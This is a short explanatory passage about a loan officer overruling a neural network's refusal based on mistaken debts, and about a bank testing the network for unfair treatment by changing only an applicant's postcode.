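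A loan officer who can overrule the network could still use the justification to decide this one application, since a refusal based only on debts listed by mistake should be overturned. To find out whether the network treats other applicants fairly, the bank would have to test the network itself, for example by changing only the postcode and checking whether the decision changes.
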